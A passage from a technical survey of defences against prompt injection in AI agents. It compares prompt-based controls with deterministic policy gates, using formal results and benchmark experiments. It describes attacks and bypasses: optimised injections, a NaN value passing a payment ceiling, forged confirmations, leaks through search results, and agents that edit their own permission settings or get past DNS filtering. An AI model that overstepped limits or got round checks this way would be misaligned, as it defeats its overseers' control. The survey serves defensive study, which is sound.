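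Bhattarai and Vu also argue that training alone can never give such a guarantee. They reason that if a model reads instructions and untrusted text in one stream, and nothing outside the stream records where each part came from, some attack text will have a chance of passing as an instruction. They mostly assert this in their proof sketch. A model that ignored all instructions would be useless, but it would be a counterexample. The claim is consistent with how soft controls have performed under adaptive attack, but proving it would require a further condition, such as that the model follows genuine instructions.

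### Rules that no gate can enforce

Premise 5, that some gate could deny every violating action, is false for some rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. Schneider's monitor follows the program's steps and halts it if the next step would break the policy, so its decisions can depend only on the current run up to that point.

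Such a monitor can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, whether a run complies must depend only on its sequence of actions, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a compliant run. If a run τ breaks the policy, then it has some finite beginning *u* such that every run starting with *u* also breaks the policy. This means the violation happens at a definite point in the run and nothing later can undo it.

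| Rule for the accounts assistant | Can such a monitor enforce it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay an unlisted account | Yes | The first such payment breaks the rule for good |
| Never email an outsider after reading the confidential notes | Yes | The history of the run settles the matter |
| Pay every valid invoice eventually | No | An unpaid invoice might still be paid tomorrow |
| Emails to suppliers reveal nothing about the confidential notes | No | It depends on what the email would have said if the notes had been different |

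The last rule is about information flow, which *Enforceable Security Policies* gives as an example of a policy that no single run can satisfy or break in isolation. Nobody can tell from one email reading "your payment is on its way" whether it is innocent or a signal that the assistant would have worded differently if the notes had contained something else.

Companies often want that last rule, but gates enforce the second one instead. FORGE and FIDES block an email if confidential text *may* have influenced it, which a monitor can determine from the run so far. Schneider's result explains why this kind of gate blocks harmless messages. A monitor cannot enforce the rule companies want, so the gate enforces a stricter one.

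Gates for agents can do a little more than Schneider's monitor, since they can refuse one call and let the agent continue. *More Enforceable Security Policies* finds that monitors that can suppress or insert individual actions can enforce a wider class of policies. Kairos, which holds an action and later releases or discards it, is roughly this kind of monitor. These monitors still work on one run at a time, so they can't determine what would have happened with different notes.

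### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

A proof can address that question even though a gate can't. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines security by comparing an agent under attack with a reference agent that has the same plan and gate, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The plan is fixed before the agent reads anything from outside, as in CaMeL, and the gate decides on every tool call and read of untrusted content.

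The definition looks at pairs of runs. Write Act(τ) for what the attacker feeds into run τ and Obs(τ) for what the attacker can observe. Two runs form a leak if

Act(τ<sub>1</sub>) = Act(τ<sub>2</sub>) and Obs(τ<sub>1</sub>) ≠ Obs(τ<sub>2</sub>).

The attacker did the same thing both times and got different results, so the difference must come from the user's private data. The agent is relatively secure if, for each of its leaks, the reference agent has a leak between the same two sets of private data. The attacker may need to give the reference agent a different input to produce that leak.

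In one of Dongol's examples, a user lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection makes it send the calendar without a request. The definition accepts this, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. If an injection makes the assistant add a password reset code, the definition rejects it, because no email would make the reference agent send one. The reference agent's behaviour determines which disclosures are permitted, so nobody has to list them.

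The comparison can be too permissive. If the reference agent tells anyone whether a guess at a secret is right, an injection that sends the whole secret still counts as relatively secure, because for any two possible secrets, some guess tells them apart. Dongol's stricter version rules this out by fixing the reference agent's input without regard to the secret.

Private data is only half of the problem for an assistant that pays bills. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, a second preprint by Dongol (2026), applies the comparison to actions. Let TE(τ) be the sequence of trusted inputs and effects in run τ. If the agent could have produced a different sequence from the same trusted inputs, then the reference must have some run ρ with

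TE(ρ) = TE(τ).

Under relative integrity, an attacker may cause only what the reference agent might also have done. Dongol applies this property to an agent that pays whatever amount an invoice states to whatever payee it names. An injection that changes the payee is acceptable, because an ordinary invoice naming that payee would have had the same effect, but one that adds a second payment is not, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice.

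The accounts assistant takes account numbers from the company's own list, so in its case a redirected payment would count as a violation. Its gate would stop that payment, but it would not stop an injection from causing a second payment to a listed supplier, which the reference would never make. The gate can therefore meet premises 1 to 4 and still fail relative integrity.

Dongol judged common defences by both standards. The verdicts concern small example agents, and several cover only the attacks in the example.

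| Defence | Leaks no more than the reference | Does only what the reference could do |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the tools an injection could call, at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Lock the tools after reading the email and the secret | No | No |
| Allow fetching of one web address, with no data attached | Yes | No |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | No | No |
| Approve the next use of a tool | No | No |
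| Approve one exact call | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions |

The result in the first row holds for every plan in Dongol's main model, provided that each injection makes a single call and the gate never restores the tools. That gate would be a poor choice for the accounts department, because the assistant would lose `pay` as soon as it opened an invoice. The fourth row is spotlighting, the only soft control in the table.

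These are single-author preprints, and an AI coding assistant helped generate the proofs. Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof, accepted all of them, so a flawed proof is a smaller risk than a real system that doesn't match the definitions. The theorems assume complete mediation, trusted inputs that outsiders can't write, and refusals that the attacker can't see. They also exclude agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent. The accounts assistant chose its calls that way when the clerk first asked it to pay the paper merchant.

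### Approving a tool and approving a call

How much a clerk's approval button achieves depends on what the click approves.

In Dongol's example, an agent repeatedly reads an email, waits for the user to approve a reply, and sends it. In one version, the user approves the tool, and the gate keeps a single flag. The approval switches the flag on, and the next message sent switches it off, whatever that message contains. If the model follows an injected instruction after the approval but before the agent sends the reply, the injected message goes out with the user's private data in it. That message also uses up the approval, so the gate then blocks the reply the user wanted to send.

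In the other version, the gate stores the exact arguments that the user approved and allows one call with those arguments. An injected message gets through only if it is identical to the approved reply, so at worst the attacker makes that reply go out early. Dongol proves that every approved reply eventually goes out and that nothing else does, for any injected use of the sending tool, as long as the model doesn't keep following injections forever.

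Timing is the remaining weakness. If the injection tries to send the private data and the data happens to match the approved reply, the message arrives one step sooner than it otherwise would. An attacker who can time messages precisely therefore learns whether the private data matches the reply, so Dongol claims security only against an attacker who observes the contents and order of messages but not their timing.

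If the clerk's click approves the tool rather than the exact call, the clerk could look at a bill for 1,240 euros and the accounts assistant could then send 4,900 euros to the wrong supplier. Premise 4 still holds in the narrow sense, because the gate checked the payment that ran, but the clerk checked a different one. If the click approves the exact call, premise 4 also covers the clerk's check, and the bank receives the payment details the clerk saw.

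### Is the guarantee trivial?

A gate that refuses unlisted accounts doesn't pay them. This result is true by construction, as are the zero crossings of Kanchi's monitor, so sceptics can say that the whole argument is uninformative.

The derivation is short, but it is useful because it changes what a company has to check. To trust a soft control, the company would have to know how the model responds to every text that an attacker might write. With a gate, it has to know things that engineers can find out by inspecting the system: where the banking credential is, which tools can edit the supplier list, and whether the executor uses the fields that the gate compared.

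Guarantees of this kind can also be hard for a designer to predict once a policy depends on the order of events. In Dongol's models, an agent that can only read mail is relatively secure, and so is one that can only fetch web pages, but an agent with both tools leaks. Even if the policy locks the sending tool after the agent reads an untrusted email and before it reads the secret, an injection can still send data left over from an earlier session.

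This answers the charge that the guarantee is worthless, but it doesn't make a gate's record of zero violations an experimental finding. One of Bhattarai and Vu's proposed criteria for success is that their design executes no calls that violate policy. Their theorem already implies that result, so the test can show that a premise is false but not that the gate resists attacks well. A gate that refuses every call would also pass. For that reason they also want fewer than 5% of actions wrongly blocked and less than a 10% loss in task success, though they report no measurements. The guarantee doesn't cover those two criteria.

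### Does it only move the trust?

The other objection is that a gate moves the company's trust from the model to the policy and the code. Bhattarai and Vu agree that their design does this, and they list what the company would have to rely on: a parser, a policy engine, a component that labels data and checks where it flows, the tool adapters and an audit log.

Moving trust can still be an improvement. Code that compares an account number with a list does the same thing however persuasive the invoice is. If someone finds a mistake in the code, a developer can usually fix it for good. Nasr and colleagues found that training a model to resist one family of attacks has tended to leave it open to others. This reply works well for premises 1 to 4 when the gate is small. It gets weaker as the system grows, because every new tool needs another adapter and may open another route around the gate.

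A rough calculation shows how doubts about the premises add up. If ε<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance that premise *i* is false, then the chance that at least one of the five is false is at most

ε<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub> + ε<sub>3</sub> + ε<sub>4</sub> + ε<sub>5</sub>.

A company that put the chance of each premise being false at 2% could be at least 90% confident in the guarantee. The remaining 10% allows for the chance that a premise is false, and is not an attack success rate. No violating action takes effect if all the premises are true, but if one is false, an attacker who finds the gap may be able to use it every time.

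The reply is weakest for premise 5. Reading the code can show that the gate enforces the policy, but not that the policy is what the company wants. Bhattarai and Vu take this difficulty more seriously than any other objection, and point out that no program can decide in general whether an arbitrary action is safe. They answer that a gate doesn't have to, because it only enforces rules that people have written, and that blocking some legitimate actions is acceptable. This is a reasonable defence of gates, but it means that premise 5 rests on the judgement of whoever writes the rules.

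Comparing the agent with a reference doesn't avoid this. Dongol doesn't count an attack that works equally well against the reference agent, reasoning that the weakness is then in the plan and the developer should fix it there. If the plan is to pay whichever account a bill names, both agents will pay a fraudster who sends a well-made bill.

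## Soft and hard controls under the same attacks

The argument for gates leads to a testable prediction. A better attack should make the model propose violating calls more often. Some of those extra proposals should become violating actions under a soft control alone, but none should under a gate whose premises hold. Testing this requires running the same attacks against both kinds of control and recording both what the model proposed and what took effect. Few people have done that. A lone author and two companies with an interest in the result ran the three experiments that come closest.

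### Four defences and an attacker who rewrites

Yin built a small agent that stores outside text in its memory and calls a tool when a user gives it a task. Its tools have real effects inside the test system, such as entering a transfer in a ledger or deleting a file. The study has 30 malicious scenarios and 20 honest ones. The fixed test used 12 attacks in each malicious scenario, eight written by Yin and four taken from AgentDojo, for 360 attempts per defence. The agent ran on DeepSeek-chat.

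Yin wrote all four defences:

- Prompt hardening tells the model to ignore instructions in outside content and to take no high-risk action unless the user explicitly asks for it.
- A keyword filter blocks text and calls that contain words such as "transfer" or "delete".
- A parameter check compares a call's arguments with lists of permitted recipients, patterns and ranges.
- A confirmation gate runs a high-risk tool only if the platform has recorded a confirmation. Text claiming that the user confirmed has no effect.

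The prompt and the keyword filter are soft controls. The parameter check and the confirmation gate are hard for the rules they enforce.

An adaptive attacker then saw why each attempt had failed and rewrote it, for three rounds and in a longer run for seven.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive, 3 rounds | Adaptive, 7 rounds | Proposal rate, fixed attacks | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
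| None | 33.3% | – | – | 49.2% | 20 of 20 |
| Prompt hardening | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.9% | 0 of 20 |
| Keyword filter | 20.0% | 46.7% | 83.3% | 49.2% | 20 of 20 |
| Parameter check | 6.7% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 49.4% | 20 of 20 |
| Confirmation gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 49.7% | 20 of 20 |

A white-box attacker, who also had the system prompt and the keyword list, did no better against the prompt or the confirmation gate. This is a weak test of the gate, because the gate uses neither the system prompt nor the keyword list.

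Repetition alone could explain the rise in successful attacks on the keyword filter, although it looks like the attacker is learning the filter's vocabulary, as Yin describes it. The fixed test counts single attempts, but the seven-round figures count a scenario as broken once any round has succeeded. If the three-round figures are counted the same way, three independent attempts, each succeeding at the fixed-test rate, would break 49% of scenarios behind the keyword filter and 19% behind the parameter check, close to the 46.7% and 20.0% that Yin found. Seven attempts would break 79% and 38%, compared with the measured 83.3% and 30.0%. The filter does fail against a persistent attacker, but we can't tell from these figures how much the attacker gained from reading the refusals.

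The parameter check is the hard control that let attacks through. These attacks used only arguments that its lists and ranges allowed, so the check enforced its rule correctly, but the rule was too loose.

### Why the two zeros differ

The hardened prompt and the confirmation gate have the same attack success rate in every column, but the model proposed the violating tool more often with the gate. It did so in 53.3% of adaptive cases, 56.7% of white-box cases and 83.3% of cases by the seventh round, and the gate refused every call. With the hardened prompt, the figures were 36.7%, 33.3% and 36.7%.

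An attacker who writes better text can make the model propose complete violating calls more often. The confirmation gate refuses every such call, so the attack success rate stays at zero. When the prompt is the only control, nothing checks the calls the model proposes, so the rate stays at zero only as long as the model proposes no complete violating calls.

Under the hardened prompt, the model still named the violating tool in 21.9% of fixed attacks, but most of these calls were incomplete, with empty or missing arguments. Yin calls this hedging, a compromise in which the model follows the planted text by naming the tool and follows the system prompt by leaving out the details. With the confirmation gate, the model filled in all the arguments in 49.7% of fixed attacks.

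How often an agent proposes the violating tool depends on its model. Yin repeated the fixed test on Llama 3.1 8B with the defences in pairs. With the prompt and the keyword filter, DeepSeek-chat proposed the violating tool in 23.3% of cases and Llama in 1.4%. With the parameter check and the confirmation gate, DeepSeek-chat proposed it in 49.7% and Llama in 31.7%. No attack succeeded against either pair with either model.

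None of Yin's attacks succeeded against the prompt. In the seven-round attacks, the attacker demanded complete arguments, invoked authority and emergencies, and used role play. A separate search over candidate attacks also failed against the prompt and filter together. Zero successes in 30 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. The attackers were also limited, because two of the models Yin asked to write attacks declined and Yin's interface did not allow attacks that use a model's internals. Yin predicts that a stronger attacker would break the prompt. Nasr and colleagues broke other prompt-based defences, but the prediction is untested for this prompt.

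The gate was certain to score zero, because it refuses high-risk calls without a confirmation and the malicious scenarios contained none. Like the zero for Kanchi's monitor, this result confirms that the software works. It also depends on nobody forging the record of confirmations. Yin cites tests of a similar gate, PPMF, in which attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time when 10% of the confirmations were forged.

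With the hardened prompt, the agent completed none of the 20 honest tasks, so it would be useless to the accounts department however secure it was. This result is probably specific to Yin's wording and scenarios, since Yin's prompt-hardening defence did well on honest tasks in the next test.

### Yin's gate on AgentDojo

Yin then tested both pairs of defences on AgentDojo's banking suite. Each defence faced 576 cases: 144 security cases, each with four styles of attack. The gate now worked mostly as an allowlist, refusing transfers to any account other than the six in the simulated bank's records.

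| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Prompt hardening (Yin's soft pair) | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| Gate and parameter check | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| AgentDojo's spotlighting | 3.1% | 88.0% |
| AgentDojo's tool filter | 0% | 25.0% |

Attacks succeeded 3 times with the gate and 25 times with no defence, a clear improvement. They succeeded 11 times with the soft pair, but the difference between the gate and the soft pair is not statistically significant by the usual two-sided test (*p* = 0.056). The undefended model already resisted most of these attacks, which left little room for any defence to show a benefit. The gate also reduced task success, partly because it refused a payee whom the user had legitimately named but whose account number the benchmark also gives to the attacker.

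All three breaches were password changes. Yin's gate classed a password change as high-risk, but it could only check the recipient, and a password change has no recipient, so it allowed the call. A gate that refused by default would have stopped all three.

Yin found another hole that no attack had used. The gate checked for recipients only in fields named `recipient`, `to`, `account`, `target` and `email`. AgentDojo's email tool names its fields `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`, so the gate never checked an email address. The hole caused no errors and blocked no legitimate emails, so the results would not have revealed it.

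In the three other AgentDojo suites, the gate made no significant difference. The attack success rates with and without it were 4.1% and 4.6% in travel, 0.4% and 0.3% in workspace, and 8.8% and 7.9% in Slack. In travel, this is because 23 of the 26 attacks that succeeded without a defence worked by changing what the agent told the user, which a gate on tool calls does not control.

Yin used the travel suite to find out what closing the holes would cost.

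| Gate | Successful attacks through tools, of 560 cases | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 76.4% |
| Original | 1 | 78.6% |
| Longer lists of tools and fields | 1 | 72.0% |
| Longer lists, and refusal when no known field is present | 0 | 54.6% |
| Longer lists, and the recipient must appear in the user's request | 0 | 66.6% |

With the longer lists, the gate began checking emails and blocked 29 calls. One was an attack, and the other 28 were messages users had asked the agent to send to their wives, whose address was not on the allowlist. Refusing calls with no recognisable recipient stopped the last attack but blocked 967 calls. Requiring the recipient to appear in the user's request did somewhat better, although only 3 of the 20 requests named one. An allowlist is poorly suited to travel but works well for banking, where a company can list its payees in advance.

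These comparisons come from single runs with one main model. Yin also found 11 attacks that AgentDojo's official checks had missed, and lost the gate's records for individual banking tasks. The small differences between defences therefore deserve little weight.

### An outside test of Progent

Yin tested a self-built gate, while Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which others had built and published. Narisetty's team works for LaunchSafe, a company that bases its own security tools on the same principle, and describes its results as preliminary.

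They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write Progent's policies. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and paired each task with every attacker goal, about 160 cases in all. They ran a standard attack without Progent, the same attack with Progent, and an adaptive attack with Progent, three times each.

The adaptive attack was one handwritten template. It presented the attacker's action as a harmless step the user had already authorised, to try to get the model that updates Progent's policy to add the action to the allowed calls.

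| Suite | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the suites | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent stopped most of the standard attacks, and the adaptive attack did no better. These results agree with the developers' own tests, in which adaptive attacks on GPT-4o succeeded between about 0.5% and 4.2% of the time.

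Average task success under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, with all of the loss in Slack and workspace tasks. Each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

The experiment does not show that the gate withstood an adaptive attacker. The fall from 4.2% to 2.6% amounts to roughly one fewer successful attack per run. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise made the text less persuasive to the agent, which would mean that the attack was weaker than the standard one. They did not test this by running the attack with Progent switched off, and they do not report how often the agent proposed the attacker's call. Without either figure, we can't tell whether the low success rate was due to the gate or to a weak attack.

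Progent also ran as a soft control, because Narisetty and colleagues let its policy model widen the policy. Their attack targeted that model and did not test Progent's deterministic check. If the attack had succeeded, it would have shown that a prompt can get a model to set a bad policy. It failed, which shows that one template did not do this with one 7-billion-parameter model.

The workspace suite adds no evidence about the defences, because the agent ignored the planted text there even without one. In the case examined, the user had asked only for a summary of appointments, and the model read the attacker's instruction but still just answered the user. The figures were reproducible across three runs, but each run used the same 160 cases.

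Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and name two attacks they did not try. One would use the model's internals to optimise the text. The other would reach the attacker's goal using only calls the policy allows.

### A boundary that also filters what the agent reads

The largest of the three experiments tests Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a control that acts on a tool's reply as well as on the call. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe it in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They all work for the data company Redpanda, which runs a fuller version of OBPE in its own products. The experiment used a simplified version that they have released.

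OBPE is a proxy that holds the credential for a company's data. It identifies the calling agent through the platform, not from anything the agent writes. It translates each call into typed fields, and allows the call, refuses it or holds it for someone's approval. It can also narrow a call before sending it on, for example by adding a condition to a search. When the reply arrives, the proxy drops records the agent isn't allowed to see, removes or masks fields, and passes on the rest.

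Two policies apply to each call. The owner of the data writes one that sets the most any agent may do, and whoever runs a particular agent can add one that restricts it further. Suppose the finance department allows payments of up to 5,000 euros to listed suppliers, and the team that runs the accounts assistant adds a limit of 2,000. The assistant can then pay up to 2,000. If the team wrote 10,000 instead, the limit would stay at 5,000. Writing *T*(·) for the set of exchanges that a policy permits,

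*T*(owner and agent policies) ⊆ *T*(owner policy alone).

Progent needs a solver to check whether a new policy is narrower than the old one. In OBPE, the combined policy is narrower by construction, because the proxy takes the lower of the two limits and keeps only the fields that both policies allow. Millstone and colleagues prove this under assumptions similar to those in the previous section, including that every call passes through the proxy and that the translation into fields is correct.

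The test of OBPE used 71 tasks with imitations of two business systems, Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which handles support requests. It covered four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Running each task three times with each of 17 combinations of model and defence gave 3,621 trials. The main comparison uses 1,704 of them. The agent had six written rules about handling data in all of these, and OBPE as well in half.

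| Outcome | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0% |
| An exact protected value appeared in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 5.5% | 0% |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The fall from 57.6% to 0.2% mostly reflects less protected data reaching the model. Prompt instructions can discourage an agent from fetching certain records, but they can't remove a secret from a record the agent has good reason to open. Forbidden changes, the outcome closest to a violating action, fell from 5.5% to zero. The written rules did lead agents to disclose less in their answers. Without the rules, 27.5% of answers contained an exact protected value.

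Many of the tasks were variants of one another, so Millstone and colleagues also calculated the differences weighting each of 35 task families equally. On this basis, failures fell by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), and safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). With a second judge model, the gain in safe and useful completion was 19.1 points.

The drop in fulfilled tasks overstates the harm to honest work. The policy was supposed to refuse ten of the 71 tasks and hold two for approval, and with OBPE the agents completed none of these twelve. They could account for up to 17 of the 18 percentage points lost. Safe completion was also almost certain to rise once most of the recorded failures were gone, because a task counted as safe only if it had none. The experiment can't show how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work, because only five tasks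 were meant to pass through it unchanged.

Part of OBPE's success comes from a soft control. In a separate comparison using Sonnet, Millstone and colleagues added OBPE's functions one at a time. With only the controls on whole records, 46.7% of trials were free of failures. Removing fields raised this to 69.4%, masking fields and guarding updates raised it to 88.6%, and searching free text for patterns that look like credentials raised it to 100%. This search is a soft control because it depends on recognising text, and Millstone and colleagues claim only best effort for it.

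They also tested a soft control that many companies use, a model that reviews the agent's answers before anyone sees them. Sonnet still failed in 58.6% of trials, because the reviewer acts only after the agent has received the data and made any changes.

In 20 of the tasks, an attacking model, Claude Opus 4.7, talked to the agent for up to 15 turns and adjusted its requests based on the agent's replies. It caused a failure in 173 of 231 runs with the prompt alone and in 2 of 227 runs with OBPE. The attacker had no information about OBPE or its policy and did not probe the proxy for errors, so these figures mainly reflect attacks by persistent persuasion.

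### What the boundary let out

In the 1,065 trials with OBPE, four answers contained a protected email address that had never reached the model. The agents had worked it out from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In some of these answers, the agent was explaining why it would not disclose the address.

Another agent extracted information through the proxy's search function. It could not see the email field, but it could search for records whose email contained a given word and see how many matched. By narrowing the search, it learned that certain names appeared in the hidden addresses. The automatic checks recorded no failure. Researchers on statistical databases described this kind of leak in the 1970s. Removing a field from the reply does not prevent it if the agent can still search by that field.

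The search code in the imitation systems mishandled the combined conditions in 116 trials, and in 65 of those it returned records that the proxy's conditions should have excluded. Leaving out all 116 trials changes the reduction in failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 points. The experiment did not test live services or the release of a held call after someone approves it.

### What the three experiments show together

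None of the three papers describes a case in which a better-worded attack got a call past a deterministic rule that covered it. The leaks they explain came from a password change with no field to check, arguments that a list allowed, and facts that an agent could infer from permitted data. Narisetty and colleagues do not explain why some attacks still succeeded against Progent, but a badly written policy could be the cause.

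This fits the prediction for gates, but the evidence is one-sided because all the attackers concentrated on persuading a model. That is the right way to attack a prompt but nearly pointless against a gate, as Yin's 83.3% proposal rate with no successes illustrates. An attacker trying to beat Yin's gate would read its list of field names and send an email. Ordinary AgentDojo attacks exposed the password hole by accident, and nobody was looking for the other hole.

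The missing experiment would therefore run the same test on several gates and several soft controls, with strong attacks optimised against each. The attacker would know each gate's policy and code, and could look for an unchecked field or a harmful call that the policy allows. The researchers would record proposals and task success, and repeat every attack with the control switched off.

### Partial substitutes

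The closest comparison so far of soft and hard controls under the same attacks uses the benchmark on which Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos, in which an attacking model rewrites each injection. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this benchmark on ten defences, four of which constrain the agent's actions. They point out that Nasr and colleagues had tested no defences that do this. The table gives some of their results for GPT-4o-mini over 389 AgentDojo cases.

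| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Optimised attack | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Detects and removes suspicious text | 0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | Uses a model to remove planted instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | Plans the calls in advance; a model judges departures | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Checks calls against a policy that a model updates | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
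| ROPE | Checks where sensitive arguments came from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Tracks data through a plan written in advance | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |

In a test using only fixed attacks, neither PIGuard nor CaMeL would have let any through. Under the optimised attack, PIGuard let through more than a quarter of attempts, while CaMeL still let through none. In one banking case, PIGuard removed the fixed attack from a bill because it read like an instruction. The optimised version looked like an ordinary invoice with an updated account number, so PIGuard left it in and the agent paid the attacker.

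The optimised attack sometimes scores below the fixed one because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written texts, whereas a real attacker could reuse an old one that worked. Their attacker did not know which defence it faced, and they ran each test once. For Progent and DRIFT, they optimised the attacks with one supporting model and measured them with another, which favours those defences. Some of the same researchers also developed ROPE. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no defence, the optimised attack succeeded only 1.8% of the time, so the benchmark is of little use for comparing defences on models like that.

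Other comparisons test gates against the same fixed attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a gate of that name, reports 24 successful attacks in 629 cases against Progent, 4 against SecureClaw and none against CaMeL. CaMeL completed 29.9% of benign tasks, while the other two each completed 60.8%.

A gate can also become ineffective when moved to a different kind of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to command-line agents, and found that neither measurably improved security in tests of five models with 200 cases each. That result covers only those adaptations, but companies also adapt published designs when they install them in their own systems.

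The choice of attack matters at least as much as the choice of gate. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) ran two kinds of attack on a modified AgentDojo. The first kind, planted instructions, succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against every defence, and 0.2% with no defence. The second kind corrupted data that the agent relied on, without telling it to do anything. These attacks succeeded in 22.2% of cases against Progent, down from 49.1% without it, and in 23.1% against CaMeL in its normal mode. Only CaMeL's strict mode stopped them all. Testing these defences with planted instructions alone would have shown little difference between them, or between having a defence and having none.

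## How flaws in a gate's implementation let forbidden calls through

To get a forbidden call past a gate, an attacker looks for an input that the gate's code handles wrongly, rather than the persuasive text they would use against a prompt or a classifier. Because the gate is deterministic, a call that exploits the flaw gets through every time, on every installation of the same build, until someone fixes the code. An attacker working through a malicious invoice usually still has to make the model propose that call, so a soft control keeps some value even when the gate is flawed.

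Fixed tests are bad at finding such flaws. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes one in the author's own gate, ScopeGate. An early version refused a payment if the amount was greater than a ceiling. The special numeric value "not a number" (NaN) is never greater than anything, so a payment with this amount passed the check. Neither honest invoices nor attacks written to persuade a model contain that value, so a tester could have run thousands of tampered invoices without noticing the flaw. Mellafe Zuvic found it with calls written to break the gate, and fixed it by requiring a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

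### Routes that skip the gate

Premise 1 of the guarantee is that every route to an effect passes through the gate. In July and August 2026, public advisories described flaws, known together as CoreBreak, in agent software from Amazon, Google and Vercel. Each flaw let someone run an agent's tools without a call from the model.

According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a logged-in user of Amazon's hosted harness could put a tool call in a request, and the harness would run it as if the model had proposed it. The call bypassed the model and the security controls attached to it, but the user could reach only the tools set up on that harness. AWS now rejects such requests before they reach the agent.

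Google's Agent Development Kit requires confirmation before some tools run, but an attacker able to insert events into the session history could forge that confirmation. The software did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that it needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. Google rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, according to *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database.

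Vercel's software relays calls from a coding agent in a sandbox to tools outside it. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* explains that the relay accepted requests from any process whose command line mentioned an approved helper script. Untrusted code in the sandbox, such as a malicious package, could therefore look up secrets or deploy software. NVD lists the same flaw in a second Vercel package. The repaired relay accepts a request only if its tool name and input match a call the model made. Each authorisation expires quickly and works only once.

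Someone who can only write an invoice could not have used these flaws directly, because they required a login, access to the session history or code running in the sandbox. But the flaws affect where a company should put its gate. If the accounts assistant's gate runs only when the harness processes a reply from the model, it misses any call that arrives another way. Such a call still has to go through the gate if the gate alone holds the banking credential, so a payment to an unlisted account fails. Network barriers can also leave routes open. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in training had got past its DNS filtering, which limits the internet names a program can look up.

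### Frameworks that leave the gate out

Developers often build agents on a framework and may assume that it checks each call. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payment company Stripe to see whether each compares a proposed call's argument values with a policy before running the call. By default, none of the three did.

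They let the model call any tool the developer had given the agent, with any arguments of the right type. Stripe's toolkit also restricts the available actions and relies on the limits of the company's access key, but it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. These defaults would let the accounts assistant pay account 6660 as easily as the paper merchant. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on a stranger's behalf.

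To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic sent a fixed call through LangChain's normal path to a simulated merchant system, and the call changed the account that receives the merchant's money. ScopeGate refused the same call because the new account was not on the merchant's list. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of agents that delegate tasks to other agents, independently reached the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph.

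Mellafe Zuvic does not call these defaults vulnerabilities, since they are documented design choices and a developer can add a check. The audit doesn't cover what Stripe's own servers may do. The fix is to check the values of every call at the point where the framework runs the tool, and to refuse anything the policy doesn't list.

### Limits that an agent can edit

Premise 2 fails if the agent can change the rules that restrict it. Dispach, a program for running agents, gives each agent a tool for editing its own settings. In one case, a user asked the agent to create a file in a folder where it had no permission to write. The agent added the user's home directory to its list of writable locations and then created the file.

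In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026), who developed the program, measured how often models widen their limits while handling ordinary requests. They protected six settings, including the writable folders, the list of people who may message the agent, and the switch for the gate on risky writes. They compared prohibitions in the prompt with a check inside the settings tool that refuses to save changes to protected settings.

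Six of the requests asked directly for a protected change, and six described only a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi. The table shows how often gpt-5.6-luna, a frontier model, saved a protected change.

| Protection | Change requested directly | Only a goal described |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Prompt that names the protected settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
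| Prompt that describes the forbidden effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Both prompts together | 1 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Check when the tool saves | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

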